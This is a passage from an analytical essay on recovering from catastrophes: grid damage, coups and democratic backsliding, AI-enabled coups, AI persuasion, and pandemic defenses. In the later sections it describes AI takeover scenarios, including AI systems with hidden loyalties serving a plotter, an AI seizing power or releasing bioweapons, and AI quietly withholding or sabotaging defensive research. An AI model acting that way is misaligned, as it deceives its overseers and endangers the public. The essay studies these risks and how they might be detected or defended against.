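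Most of these recoveries had outside help. Ukraine imported electricity from the European Union and received transformers from other countries. American aid and trade helped Japan rebuild. After Hurricane Maria wrecked Puerto Rico's grid in 2017, mainland crews and equipment helped restore it, but the last customers waited about 11 months for power. A study for the island's government estimated 2,975 excess deaths in the first six months after the storm.

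Help changes the model's threshold. If outsiders repair g points a week, the threshold becomes

1 − (b − g) ÷ m

With the earlier numbers, 2 points of help a week raise the threshold from 60% to 80% damage, so a region with 70% damage recovers. With 4 points, the threshold reaches 100%, so a region recovers from anything short of total destruction. With more than 4, even a destroyed region recovers.

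Suppose three regions each suffer 70% damage and have to share 2 points of help. Splitting the help equally raises each region's threshold to only about 67%, so all three keep deteriorating. If one region gets all the help, it takes eight weeks to fall below 60% damage, where it can recover alone. By then the other two are 81% damaged, too much for the same help to reverse. Help that could rescue any one region might therefore rescue only one of the three.

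The early months of the COVID-19 pandemic were a mild real example. The virus reached most countries within a few months, and by late April 2020 the World Trade Organization counted 80 countries and customs territories that had banned or limited exports of medical supplies and other goods. Trade recovered, but for a while each country could get less help because the others needed the same goods.

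An attacker would find it hard to destroy the means of recovery in every region at once. Countries use different equipment and software, and many places would have lost little even in an attack much worse than NotPetya. Shared AI models and cloud services could reduce that variety. A pandemic could reach every region without shared software, and it could kill or sicken the repair crews.

Even a worldwide breakdown might not be permanent. Around 1200 BC, the palace societies of Greece and several neighboring states fell within a few decades, for reasons historians still dispute. Greece appears to have lost writing for roughly 400 years before people there adopted a new alphabet. That loss still counts as recoverable in the strict sense, even though generations lived with it.

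### Rehearsals that leave out the usual help

A company could measure how long it would take to recover by rehearsing on a copy of its network. It would wipe the copy, including the directory and every connected backup, and have staff rebuild it from offline backups, first with help from its usual suppliers and then without it. The difference between the two times would show how much the company relies on help that might not come.

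Grid operators could do something similar on a larger scale. Around 2018, the US defense research agency DARPA had crews restart an isolated grid on Plum Island, New York, while a team of testers kept attacking it. Repeating that test with AI systems on both sides and different levels of initial damage would give estimates of m and b. North American utilities also rehearse their response to attacks every two years in GridEx. Organizers could have every region request the same crews and spare transformers on the same day, then count the unfilled requests.

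Researchers could already test the model's main assumption against records of past storms. Oak Ridge National Laboratory has published years of outage figures for American counties. These could show whether crews restore fewer customers per day when a larger share of a region is without power, after allowing for storm severity and the number of outside workers. If restoration doesn't slow down, the feedback from damage to repair capacity is weak at that scale. If it slows sharply once neighboring states also lose power, outside help probably made a threshold hard to see in smaller outages.

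## Whether political takeovers can be reversed

A region with a wrecked grid can borrow crews and transformers from its neighbors, but a country recovering from a political takeover has to rely mostly on its own judges, election officials, journalists and security forces, and whoever took power gets to appoint them.

Entrenchment could therefore cause a permanent loss without killing anyone. As with a badly damaged grid, there may be a point beyond which damage accumulates faster than it can be repaired, but in a political takeover someone is deliberately pushing the country toward that point.

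### How the winners stay

In a coup, a small group detains the head of government, occupies the broadcaster and blocks the legislature. Most officers and officials aren't in the plot, and in the first hours they have to guess who will win, because backing the loser may mean prison. If enough of them obey, even reluctantly, the plotters can then act against the people who might reverse the coup. *The Myth of Democratic Resilience* (Bianchi, Cheeseman and Cyr, 2025) recounts how the new rulers suspended the constitution and political parties after recent coups in Burkina Faso, Mali and Niger. The juntas in Burkina Faso and Niger then postponed the elections that would have returned power to civilians.

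Taking over through elections is slower, and every step can look legal. El Salvador went through the process unusually fast. Nayib Bukele won the presidency in 2019 by promising to defeat the country's gangs. His party gained control of Congress and replaced judges on the highest court. The constitution barred a president from immediate re-election, but with the new judges in place, Bukele ran again in 2024 and won. In 2025, Congress abolished presidential term limits. Each step removed an obstacle to the next. His approval rating has stayed above 80%, so evidently many voters didn't object.

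Governments that are making their countries less democratic usually go after the media and civil society groups first, according to V-Dem, a project at the University of Gothenburg that rates countries' democracy with the help of thousands of experts. The people most likely to raise the alarm therefore tend to be silenced early. *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) counted 44 countries that were becoming less democratic at the end of 2025. Governments had increased media censorship in 32 of them and repression of civil society groups in 30, and had weakened the independence of election authorities in 25.

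Even with a free press, defenders often disagree about whether an attack is happening. Somer and McCoy (2026), in *Alarm or Caution*, call this "regime uncertainty". In 2010, Turkey's government asked voters to approve 26 constitutional amendments as a single package. Most were popular reforms, but a few let the government fill the courts with loyalists. Some democrats supported the package anyway, under the slogan "Insufficient but Yes".

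Reacting too strongly can also help the attacker. Opponents of Hugo Chávez in Venezuela tried a military coup and a general strike in 2002 and 2003, and then boycotted the legislative elections of 2005. The boycott left his party in complete control of the legislature.

### How often countries come back

The standard list of coups doesn't record reversals. Powell and Thyne (2011), in *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010*, counted 457 attempts, about half of them successful. They count a coup as successful if the plotters hold power for at least seven days, so a coup reversed after that still counts as a success. *Leadership Transitions and Survival*, a dissertation that uses a later version of the data, counts 245 leaders removed by coups between 1950 and 2024.

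The best evidence on reversal comes from V-Dem's index of electoral democracy, which runs from 0 to 1. In *When Autocratization is Reversed*, Nord, Angiolillo and colleagues (2024) identified slides toward authoritarian rule that lowered a country's score by at least 0.1. They counted a slide as reversed if an improvement of at least 0.1 began within five years of its end. Of the 204 slides that ended between 1900 and 2022, 98 (48%) were reversed. Since the mid-1990s, 32 of 46 (70%) have been reversed.

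That 70% probably overstates the recent rate of reversal, because quick reversals finish early while long slides remain unfinished. Another 40 slides were still under way in 2022. If none of them ever reversed, the recent share would be 32 out of 86, or 37%, below the 42% for earlier years. Nord, Angiolillo and colleagues suggested that about 28 of the 40 might reverse if the trend continued, but this assumes that the unfinished cases resemble the finished ones.

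The picture is similar for countries that started out as democracies. V-Dem found 99 slides away from democracy in these countries between 1900 and 2023. Democracy broke down in about 80% of them, and 46% of the 99 recovered after a breakdown. In the successful cases, the slide stopped on average within four years of its start and was reversed within six, which is roughly one electoral cycle. With the possible exception of Bolivia, no democracy that broke down has returned to its former level after a slide of more than a decade.

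A dictatorship can still end after ten years, but the method counts only improvements that come soon after the slide. Ghana began to democratize in 1992, after a coup in 1981, but Nord, Angiolillo and colleagues treat that as a new development because a decade of fairly stable military rule separated the two. Many other long-standing autocracies also democratized in the 1990s, partly because the Soviet Union collapsed. The record therefore contains many long dictatorships but no proven case of one that was irreversible in the strict sense, although people still lost decades living under them.

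### How long the gains last

Democracy is easier to restore than to maintain afterward. After Argentina's military took power in 1962, the country's democracy score fell from 0.49 to 0.27, then recovered to 0.51 by 1964. Argentina had another coup in 1966 and held elections in 1973, but the military seized power again in 1976 and ruled for seven years.

Bianchi and colleagues checked whether countries that had returned to democracy held their new level of democracy for five years. About 82% did before 1994, but nearly 90% have failed to since then. Of the later group, only Mali and Malawi lasted five years, and both stopped being democracies in the sixth.

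The 90% figure calls for some caution. Bianchi and colleagues list 21 recent cases, but their percentage implies 19, and five of the 21 had returned to democracy too recently to judge. Excluding those five, two successes in 16 cases would still mean an 88% failure rate. More importantly, they count a country as a failure if its score drops by more than 0.05, half the fall that V-Dem requires for a slide, so some of the failures may be modest declines.

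Somer and McCoy used a different set of 25 countries that had backslid since 1990. Four had regained their original quality of democracy, and only Sri Lanka had kept it for more than five years. Bianchi and colleagues, by contrast, cite Sri Lanka as a recovery that went wrong. The president elected in 2015 to limit the powers of his office tried in 2018 to install his authoritarian predecessor as prime minister.

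Recoveries fail partly because the old government's appointees and allies stay in office. In Poland, the Law and Justice party lost its majority in 2023, but the constitutional court it had filled with loyalists obstructed the new government's attempt to depoliticize the media, and a president allied with the party could veto bills. New leaders must either work around such people for years or break the rules to remove them, which weakens the law they promised to restore. Some also come to like the powers they inherited. Zambia's opposition won in 2021 and began with reforms, but by 2025 V-Dem rated the country as slipping back toward autocracy.

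### Six hours in Seoul, five years in Myanmar

Two recent takeovers show how much depends on who has to cooperate.

| | South Korea, December 2024 | Myanmar, February 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Who attacked | President Yoon Suk Yeol, who declared martial law | The army, which detained Aung San Suu Kyi and other elected leaders |
| Who could legally undo it | The National Assembly, by majority vote | A new parliament, due to meet that day, whose leaders were under arrest |
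| What happened first | The Assembly voted against martial law within three hours, and Yoon lifted it about six hours after declaring it | The army declared an emergency and shot protesters, and a civil war followed |
| Position at the end of 2025 | The Constitutional Court had removed Yoon, and voters had chosen a successor | The army still ruled, and had begun an election that observers called neither free nor fair |

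Yoon sent soldiers and police to the Assembly, but 190 lawmakers got in, some by climbing fences, and all of them voted to end martial law. Many of the soldiers moved slowly. The Constitutional Court later gave part of the credit to citizens who resisted and to troops who carried out their orders half-heartedly.

Myanmar had far more popular resistance. Doctors, teachers, railway workers and bank staff went on strike, and millions of people protested. The resistance damaged the junta but didn't remove it, because the army mostly held together. This comparison suggests that refusals by the security forces matter most.

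Two cases can't prove that, and these two differ in many other ways. South Korea is rich and had been a democracy for over three decades. Myanmar's army had never given up control of the security ministries. Yoon also attacked a legislature his opponents controlled. V-Dem's researchers find that legislatures can usually do very little once democracy is eroding, perhaps because someone who attacks it gradually tends to win control of the legislature first.

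Hungary is a test of the slow route. It was a liberal democracy when Viktor Orbán came to power in 2010. By the end of 2025, its score on V-Dem's liberal democracy index had fallen further than that of any other country in a similar ongoing decline, and V-Dem had rated it an autocracy since 2018. The April 2026 election came sixteen years after Orbán took power, well past the ten-year mark. Such an election can show whether an entrenched party can still lose office, but Poland suggests that reversing a takeover requires more than winning, since any new government inherits sixteen years of appointments. By the five-year standard, no Hungarian recovery could count as lasting before 2031.

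### A coup with fewer people

Soldiers can stall a takeover only if the plotters need them. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) notes that even dictators depend on troops to use force, civil servants to run the government and workers to keep the economy going. Davidson, who works at the research institute Forethought, and his co-authors argue that AI could remove this check on their power once it surpasses the best human experts in areas such as weapons development, strategic planning and hacking.

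They describe three ways this could happen:

- A head of state or another leader could replace officials and soldiers with AI systems that obey only that leader.
- Someone who builds AI systems could give them a secret loyalty that buyers, including armies, fail to detect.
- A few people inside an AI company or a government could get exclusive use of the strongest systems and have them plan a takeover that nobody else could match.

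They think the likeliest plotters are leaders of AI companies, heads of state and military officials, and that even established democracies are at risk.

Suppose a coup needs 50 commanders to obey, and each has an independent 90% chance of obeying. The chance that all 50 obey is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. If AI does the work of 40 of them, the chance that the remaining ten all obey is about 35%. Real commanders watch one another, so their choices aren't independent, but a plan that needs fewer people still has fewer ways to fail.

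Copies of perhaps one model would fill the other 40 posts, and copies tend to behave alike. If the model obeys unlawful orders, all 40 will obey them. But if its developers have reliably trained it to refuse, that would be a stronger safeguard against a coup than any army has had. AI could therefore make coups harder, depending on who controls the training and whether anyone else can check it. Davidson and colleagues recommend rules requiring AI to refuse unlawful orders, along with audits for hidden loyalties.

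AI may affect recovery from a coup more than the coup itself. Dictatorships often end because guards stop obeying, rival factions split or the ruler dies without an agreed successor. AI enforcers wouldn't grow tired of a ruler or fear prosecution under the next one. The surveillance that Drexler proposes for stopping dangerous weapons would also help whoever had captured the state find opponents early.

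### Reasons for doubt

Rulers will depend on people for some time. An AI system can draft orders and read everyone's messages, but somebody still has to arrest the legislators, and factories and power stations need workers. Until robots can do most of this work, strikes and mutinies can threaten a ruler who relies on AI. This protection is weaker in countries where a small, loyal security force is already enough to hold power. In Myanmar, mass strikes failed to reverse the 2021 coup even though the army did not rely on AI.

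Rival powers are another obstacle, because other governments and companies would also have strong AI and might resist a group trying to take over the world. Outside powers have been much less willing to rescue a single country, and V-Dem's researchers found that foreign pressure helps only where strong democratic forces already exist at home. Rivals therefore make permanent control of the whole world less likely but leave many national takeovers in place. While rivals remain, a captured country could still change one day because its neighbors did.

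A plotter would also have to trust the AI. In a discussion of *AI-enabled coups* on the forum LessWrong, one commenter argued that a person who used AI to seize power would make it very easy for the AI to take that power for itself, because few humans would be left to keep it in check. This risk might make a cautious plotter hesitate. Others might overrate their control over the AI, and their attempts would then combine the dangers of a human takeover and a rogue agent.

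### What the persuasion studies measure

AI might also help someone win the first election. The evidence that AI can change political opinions is now fairly strong. Before the 2024 US presidential election, a team led by Hause Lin had about 2,300 Americans chat with a model that argued for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. The pro-Harris model moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points toward her on a 100-point scale, several times the usual effect of a video ad. The pro-Trump model moved likely Harris voters about 1.5 points toward him. In similar experiments before the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland, the models moved opposing voters by around 10 points.

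A larger set of experiments, led by Kobi Hackenburg, tested 19 models on nearly 77,000 people in Britain and more than 700 political issues. Training a model specifically to persuade made it up to 51% more persuasive. The methods that increased persuasiveness also tended to make models less accurate.

But these people had agreed to talk to a chatbot, and a campaign would have to get voters to do the same. In 2018, Joshua Kalla and David Broockman pooled 49 field experiments on ordinary campaign contact and advertising in American general elections and estimated that the average effect on people's choice of candidate was zero. If 5% of voters had a long political conversation with a chatbot and 3% of those switched sides, that would change 0.15% of the votes and move the margin by 0.3 points, which could decide only a very close race. Opponents can use chatbots too, so the effects may partly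 cancel.

In 2024, researchers at the Alan Turing Institute looked at 112 national elections held or due since the start of 2023. They identified AI-enabled interference in 19, but found no clear evidence that it had changed a result. Romania's constitutional court annulled the first round of a presidential election in 2024 over evidence of Russian interference, and voters voted again in 2025. That remedy needs a court that voters can trust, because a captured court could use the same power to cancel an election that the government had lost.

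The experiments also leave out most of what makes a captured election hard to reverse. Bukele was popular, and he entrenched himself by controlling the judges. A government at that stage gains more from censoring critics and choosing who counts the votes than from winning arguments. The more relevant danger from persuasive AI may be a state that decides which chatbots its citizens can use, because then only one side can persuade them, but none of these experiments tests that case.

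### Do past reversal rates still apply?

The historical rates come from a time when every ruler needed many willing helpers. If rulers no longer needed them, that would affect some routes to reversal more than others.

Elections, court rulings and mass protests each depend on somebody inside the state choosing to count the votes honestly, enforce the judgment or hold fire. V-Dem's researchers found that election integrity helped in almost half of the reversals between 2000 and 2023, but we could infer little from that finding if AI systems loyal to the ruler did the counting and the policing. Foreign armies would matter as much as before, since they don't need the ruler's own staff to defect. Rulers might still make blunders, such as calling a referendum they then lose, though good AI advice could make this rarer.

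Past rates of reversal are probably a fair guide for the next few years, and so is the advice to act within the first electoral cycle. The rates become less useful as governments hand enforcement to machines, and they could be badly misleading about a fully automated state. Nobody knows how soon such a state might exist.

Historians and political scientists could go through the 98 reversals and the failed half of Powell and Thyne's coup attempts, and record how often soldiers, police or officials decided the outcome by refusing to cooperate. If such refusals decided nearly all of them, the old rates would be almost useless for takeovers that don't depend on people who could refuse. If most rulers fell to economic failure or foreign pressure while their guards stayed loyal, more of the record would still apply.

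Governments could also measure this limit on state power directly by counting how many people would have to agree before the state could shut down the phone network, arrest a legislator or change a vote total, and checking each year whether the number has fallen. Where AI systems already do part of this work, testers could order them to do something plainly unlawful and see whether they refuse. Other testers could plant a hidden loyalty in a model and see whether auditors find it.

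## Whether preparation can make an irreversible domain recoverable

South Korea reversed martial law partly because enough people were in a position to refuse. Preparation may matter just as much against weapons. Smallpox used to kill around three in ten of the people who caught it, and the virus is still as deadly. But the biologist Kevin Esvelt notes in *Delay, Detect, Defend* (Geneva Centre for Security Policy, 2022) that there is a stockpile of 300 million vaccine doses. With those doses, doctors would have a good chance of stopping the virus if someone released it today.

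If irreversibility depends partly on preparation, defenders may be able to turn an irreversible domain into a recoverable one. That would weaken the single domain theorem, because an attack that would be decisive today might not be after ten years of work. Drexler also wanted defenders to prepare early, but he hoped to make successful attacks all but impossible. The more modest claim about pandemics is that someone could release a pathogen and still do limited damage.

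### Two weak measures that work together

If protective measures prevent a share c of infections, the reproduction number falls from R to R × (1 − c). The outbreak shrinks if

c > 1 − 1/R

If R is 4, c has to exceed 75%. Suppose masks prevent 50% of infections and cleaner air prevents 60%. Masks alone would lower R to 2 and cleaner air alone would lower it to 1.6, so the outbreak would keep growing either way. If the two measures work independently, using both would lower R to 4 × 0.5 × 0.4, or 0.8.

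Standard epidemic theory also predicts how many people eventually catch the disease. If R stays above 1 and everyone is equally likely to meet everyone else, the share z who catch it satisfies

z = 1 − e^(−Rz)

If R is below 1, each initial case leads to an average of 1 ÷ (1 − R) total cases, including itself. The table applies these formulas to an attack that infects 1,000 people in a country of 50 million.

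| Measures | R | People who eventually catch the disease |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 49 million |
| Masks | 2 | 40 million |
| Cleaner air | 1.6 | 32 million |
| Both | 0.8 | 5,000 |

Neither measure looks impressive alone, but adding masks to cleaner air reduces the toll from 32 million people to 5,000. In practice the combination would be weaker, because the people who wear masks are often the ones who would have bought an air filter. R goes back to 4 if people abandon these measures before a vaccine arrives.

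### Buterin's program

The best-known program of this kind is defensive acceleration. Buterin (2025) argues in *d/acc* for speeding up technologies that help defenders more than attackers, and for choosing ones that don't give central authorities more power. He worries that when attacking is easy, someone will offer to protect everybody and then stay in charge permanently. He also thinks authorities can be a source of risk, citing the World Health Organization, which took years to acknowledge that COVID-19 is airborne.

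Buterin illustrates the idea with a story set in 2042. A new virus appears, pocket air testers get a software update to detect it, and most people carry on as usual because buildings already filter their air. About 60% of people wear a mask when the tester beeps and stay home if they test positive. Two months later the outbreak is over. If those 60% stopped passing on the virus entirely, an R of 4 would fall to 1.6, and the filters would have to prevent only about 38% of the remaining infections to bring R down to 1.

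The objection Buterin found most compelling is that filters and testers might take decades to spread, while some people expect superintelligence within about six years, so speeding up the good technologies may not be enough without slowing the dangerous ones. He accepts much of this. He would begin by making people legally liable for the harm their AI systems do, and perhaps also the owners of any equipment that a hostile AI takes over. If that weren't enough, he would want governments to be able to cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for a year or two. Industrial AI chips could, for example, stop working unless three international bodies signed off every week. He thinks one year of emergency effort could easily achieve as much as a hundred years of complacent work.

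Buterin's *My response to AI 2027* (July 2025) addresses the scenario that Kokotajlo wrote with several others. In the scenario's darker ending, a superintelligent AI called Consensus-1 secretly spreads a dozen biological weapons through the world's cities in 2030 and kills nearly everyone within hours. Buterin objects that the leading AI gains enormous powers while everyone else's defenses stay about where they are now, even though medicine cures cancer and even aging by 2029 in the same scenario. He argues that if the strongest AI can cover the prairies with factories by 2030, the second-strongest can put sensors, lamps and filters in people's buildings.

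Buterin estimates that better air could cut transmission fourfold, instant testing threefold if infected people then stayed home, and a stronger immune response 1.5-fold. Together these would cut transmission 18-fold, and he gives a range of 10 to 20. He says this would stop every existing airborne disease, even measles. In a population with no immunity, a person with measles infects roughly 12 to 18 others on average, so an 18-fold cut would barely stop it at the upper end of that range and a tenfold cut wouldn't stop it even at the lower end.

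The estimate also depends on nearly everyone taking part. If only half of people benefited from each measure, and a different half each time, the factors would shrink to 1.6, 1.5 and 1.2. Together they would divide R by about 2.9, so a virus with an R of 4 would drop to about 1.4 and still spread.

Buterin expects that a biological war with a superintelligent AI would be extremely dangerous whatever people did, but he thinks a high chance that the attack would at least partly fail might deter an AI that already held a powerful position. His argument depends on three conditions: Consensus-1 must not control all the local police and security forces, must not be able to hack every country's defenses at once, and must not have persuaded people that they don't need to defend themselves.

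### Who would build the defenses?

Kokotajlo reposted the essay with his comments in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* (2025). He agrees that careful preparation could foil any particular attack. But he expects that by 2028 the leading AI companies would have merged with their rivals or crushed them, so the only AI systems able to invent these defenses would be the hostile ones. The researcher Abram Demski likewise argued in the discussion that if all the best AIs belong to one coalition, they can fail to invent a filter that would get in the way of a takeover, or can supply a bad one. He doubts that even hundreds of competing companies would help much, since they would all train their models on similar data with similar methods.

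Tom Davidson, co-author of *AI-Enabled Coups*, thought people might catch an AI holding back on defensive projects. A company's staff could separately ask the AI and human experts for the 50 most promising projects. If the experts suggested an excellent project that the AI had left out, the staff could treat that as a warning and train the model not to hold back. Davidson admitted that a company probably wouldn't go to this trouble. Kokotajlo replied that an AI could present many impressive defensive projects and neglect only the ones that would stop it, and that people would never agree that the omission was sinister.

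They also disagreed about how far behind the defenders could safely be. Kokotajlo thought a hostile AI with a six-month lead would probably win, because it could think of a strategy the defenders had missed or sabotage their work. He would be more hopeful if several American companies stayed within three months of the leader. But at least one of them would need a trustworthy AI, and he expected that making it trustworthy would take more than three months of extra work. Davidson thought a six-month lag would be fine because installing equipment across the physical world takes years for everybody, including a hostile AI.

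Let A be the time an attacker needs to prepare once it has some new ability, L the defenders' lag in getting the same ability, and B the time they need to build and install a defense. They are ready in time if

L + B < A

If an attacker needs two years to build a robot army and the defenders need one year to respond, the defenders can tolerate a six-month lag. If the attacker needs three months to make a pathogen and the defenders still need a year, the defenders lose even with no lag. Davidson's argument is therefore strong for robot armies and weak for pathogens. A rogue agent that depended on people to run its power stations would have to build robots before it could do without people, which also supports Davidson's argument. Human terrorists who don't care what happens afterward have no such reason to wait.

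The other way to satisfy the inequality is to make B small by installing the defenses in advance. This also removes much of the worry about who would invent them. People can design good masks without a superintelligent AI, and a hostile AI that arrives in 2030 can't withhold equipment that people bought in 2027. The AI could still look for a way around that equipment.

Kokotajlo also disagrees with Buterin about what kind of defense to build. Buterin would rather "armor the sheep" than "hunt down all the wolves", since a hostile AI could take over any system of universal surveillance and use it against people. Kokotajlo prefers armor too, where it is available. But he points out that societies deal with murder by catching murderers, because giving everyone body armor isn't feasible, and he thinks superintelligence is similar. He accepts that defenses like Buterin's could prevent a sudden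 massacre, but he doesn't think they would win the war that followed, in which the AI would command forces built by the world's two largest economies.

### What people could install now

Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who runs the biosecurity program at the funder Open Philanthropy (since renamed Coefficient Giving), has the most specific plan. *The four pillars* (2025) starts from the premise that preparing vaccines for a list of known threats won't stop a determined adversary, who can choose one that isn't on the list. But every pathogen has to get into the body, usually through the lungs in rich countries, and a mask can block it even if nobody has identified it. Snyder-Beattie thinks that respirators, protected buildings and early detection could be in place by the end of 2027 for less than $1 billion. His team, which hopes to fund the plan, believes that all of it together, including rapid medical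 treatments, could cut the worst biological risks by at least half, according to the podcast 80,000 Hours.

| Measure | Effect | Cost | Readiness | Time to deploy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reusable rubber respirators | Wearer inhales 100 times fewer particles, or better | $20–80 each | On sale | 24 hours is the goal, from a stockpile |
| Far-UVC lamps | Kill most airborne germs in a room within minutes | $10,000–20,000 a year per 100 square meters, at 2022 prices | On sale, but with few safety studies as of 2022 | Has to be in place beforehand |
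| Emergency sealing and filtering of buildings | Goal of 1,000 to 100,000 times fewer germs | $5–10 million a year to develop a guide | Speculative | Two weeks is the goal |
| Vaccine within 100 days | 8.3 million fewer COVID-19 deaths, in a model | The model covers benefits only | An international goal | 100 days to the first doses, then months |
| Sealed shelters | Could protect about 0.2% of the world's people | Already built in Finland and Switzerland | In place | At once, until the food runs out |

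The respirators do more for recovery capacity than for R. *The four pillars* cites studies suggesting that 12 to 45 million protected workers could keep American power, water and hospitals running while everyone else stayed home. Forty million respirators at $50 each would cost $2 billion. The plan's stated goal is 30 million for under $500 million, or less than $17 each, which is below its own price range. That would require a bulk discount, which may be realistic since some overseas manufacturers claim to make them for under $5.

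If two people both wear masks that filter out 99% of particles in each direction, each breathes in about a ten-thousandth of the particles they otherwise would from the other. But people take masks off to eat and sleep. If someone is unprotected for 5% of their exposure, a 100-fold reduction shrinks to about 17-fold, so the plan also needs buildings with clean air.

Far-UVC is ultraviolet light at wavelengths that kill germs but barely penetrate skin or eyes. According to Esvelt's GCSP paper, each dose of one to two millijoules per square centimeter kills about 90% of the germs it reaches. An American guideline limits skin exposure to 478 millijoules per square centimeter a day. Spread over eight hours, that is about 5 millijoules every five minutes, enough to kill more than 99% of the germs drifting around a room. One second of exposure delivers only 0.017 millijoules, which kills at most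 about 4% of the germs passing directly between two people in conversation. Esvelt therefore expected that even lamps everywhere would probably fail to contain a new disease as contagious as measles. He hoped for LEDs that would brighten when they detected someone speaking, but they would have to become at least 50 times more efficient to compete on price.

The plan also includes a cheaper emergency option, triethylene glycol, a chemical used in gas processing that seems to kill germs when released as a vapor and to be very safe to breathe. American factories already make enough each year to treat all the country's industrial floor space continuously. *The four pillars* calls for more studies before anyone relies on it.

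### Vaccines in a hundred days

The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, which funds vaccine development, proposed in 2021 that the world should be able to produce a vaccine within 100 days of recognizing a new threat, about a third of the time the first COVID-19 vaccine took. To estimate what this would have changed, Barnsley, Olivera Mesa and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of the 100 days mission for vaccines on COVID-19*, fitted a model of the pandemic to excess deaths in 180 countries and territories, excluding China. They then reran it with vaccination starting on April 20, 2020, 232 days before it actually began.

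In that version, 8.33 million fewer people died by the end of 2021. With more factories and stronger health systems as well, the figure rose to 11.01 million. If governments had used the early vaccines to lift restrictions sooner, it dropped to 5.76 million. Only 0.26 million of the 8.33 million lives saved were in low-income countries, because the model kept the slow real-world rollout there.

Those gains come on top of the lockdowns that countries imposed at the time. Without such measures, 100 days can be far too long, so fast vaccines can turn an irreversible loss into a recoverable one only if something else slows the disease first. If cases double every three days, 100 days allows 33 doublings, enough in theory to get from one person to the entire population of the world. Esvelt told 80,000 Hours that Omicron infected half of Europe and a quarter of the United States within 100 days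 of its first sequencing, and an attacker could start an outbreak in several airports at once. If masks and cleaner air stretched the doubling time to ten days, one case would become only about 1,000 in the same period.

The newest trial connected to Buterin's program is a small step. An open-source COVID-19 vaccine that his Balvi fund helped pay for was heading for clinical trials in Australia in March 2026, according to MEXC's *Vitalik Backs PopVax's Open-Source COVID Vaccine Push* (2026).

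### Attacks the plan doesn't fit

Esvelt's GCSP paper sorts self-spreading agents by how well people could respond to them. The gene drive, a genetic edit that spreads through a wild species over many generations, is at the easy end. Esvelt kept the idea to himself until he was confident that a second gene drive could overwrite the first, and his team published its experiment only after the reversal worked. He puts agents that would outrun any treatment people could develop and distribute at the other end. Medical preparation can't make those recoverable, so defense would depend entirely on physical barriers.

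Mirror bacteria, hypothetical microbes whose molecules are mirror images of those in ordinary life, would be a hard case for barriers too. Biologists have warned that in the worst case they could infect people, animals and plants and survive in soil and dust. Keeping away from other people wouldn't help, and a mask would protect its wearer only 100-fold, instead of the 10,000-fold possible when the infected person wears one too. *The four pillars* is less confident in its respirators here. The Finnish and Swiss shelters would keep some people alive, but those people would eventually have to come out for food, and masks don't protect crops. So shelters might prevent immediate extinction without providing a way to rebuild.

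People may cooperate more readily in the worst pandemics than in moderate ones. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Buterin called COVID-19 a nearly perfect political trap because it was only moderately deadly. He thinks nobody would have cared about another flu, and everyone would have agreed to shut down in early 2020 if COVID-19 had killed 45% of patients. Snyder-Beattie similarly assumes that people will wear respirators properly once infection means certain death. This is plausible, and it suggests that people would resist protective measures most strongly in pandemics that society could survive without them.

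The dangerous exception is a disease that looks mild until most people have it. Snyder-Beattie wants any new pathogen detected by the time 0.1% of people have had it, but American sewage sequencing can't do that for a virus like COVID-19. A hostile AI could also turn public opinion against preparing before it attacks. One commenter on Kokotajlo's post guessed that fewer than 1% of people would prepare, and that an AI planning an attack would make preparing look foolish. This is less of a problem for air filters than for masks, because landlords can install filters once and they work whether or not the people inside believe in them.

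### When defenses at home encourage an attack

A writer at The Course Correct, a blog on catastrophic risk, uses three invented countries to dispute the common assumption that defenses are harmless at worst. Countryland would have to spend three times as much to invade Nationplace as Nationplace would spend to stop it, a ratio of 3:1. Nationplace could invade Countryland for a sixth of what Countryland would need to stop it, or 1:6. The ratios multiply to 1:2, and a product below 1 means that both sides have reason to prefer attacking. When Countryland builds walls until the second ratio is 1:1, the product becomes 3:1 and both prefer to defend.

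But a third country, Stateground, has secretly stockpiled contagious weapons. It never used them on Countryland because the disease would have come back across the border. The new walls keep the disease in, so the attack becomes much safer for Stateground, and the balance between those two countries falls to perhaps 1:50. The geometric mean of 3:1 and 1:50 is about 1:4, so the region now favors attack. All the numbers are invented, and the writer says nobody knows the right way to combine such ratios.

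The same thing could happen with filters and masks because of the epidemic threshold. Suppose a state brings its own R down to 0.8 while its rivals stay at 4. Each infected traveler who comes home leads to only about five cases, whereas an epidemic in a rival state would infect nearly everyone. The state's defenses have removed the main reason not to use a contagious weapon, and its rivals can see that. They may respond by building weapons of their own or by striking first.

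I think the danger is real but limited to conflicts where a state is willing to use such a weapon and countries' defenses differ greatly. It hardly applies to a lone terrorist or a cult, and The Course Correct accepts that some defensive technologies in biology are very promising for that reason. The best remedy is probably to share those technologies. If Stateground's neighbors also had an R of 0.8, its weapons would be nearly useless against them. Buterin prefers open-source vaccines and cheap equipment that anyone can make, which would help, whereas a national stockpile kept for one country's workers would not.

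### Staying prepared

Defenses also have to last. A workshop report by CGSR (2026), a research center at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, describes a "boom-and-bust cycle" of White House interest in leading on biosecurity over nearly 30 years and six administrations. According to the report, people took American leadership for granted two years earlier but no longer do.

The US mask supply shows how preparation can lapse between crises. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Protecting U.S. Critical Infrastructure with Resilience Caches of Reusable Respirators*, the national stockpile held about 540 million disposable N95 masks in 2022. That would last less than 11 days if the country's roughly 50 million essential workers each used one a day. Many states had already begun to discard the equipment they bought in 2020 as it expired. In the discussion of Kokotajlo's post,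 Eliezer Yudkowsky pointed out that even COVID-19 didn't lead governments to end risky research on viruses, let alone invest heavily in defenses against the next pandemic.

Lapses in preparation undo much of its benefit. Suppose the annual risk of an irreversible pandemic is 1% in an unprepared country and 0.1% in a prepared one. A country that is prepared half the time faces an average risk of 0.55%, more than half that of a country that never prepares. An attacker who can watch and wait will choose the unprepared years, which brings the average risk back toward 1%.

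Reusable respirators help because they last more than ten years in storage. Replacing a tenth of a 30-million stockpile every year would cost about $150 million at $50 each. That is small for a national government, but easy to cut in a year without a pandemic. Cleaner air is more likely to last as a defense because it is useful in ordinary years. Esvelt expected employers to eventually pay for germ-killing lamps to reduce sick days, in which case the defense would continue even under a president with no interest in pandemics.

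### Measuring preparedness

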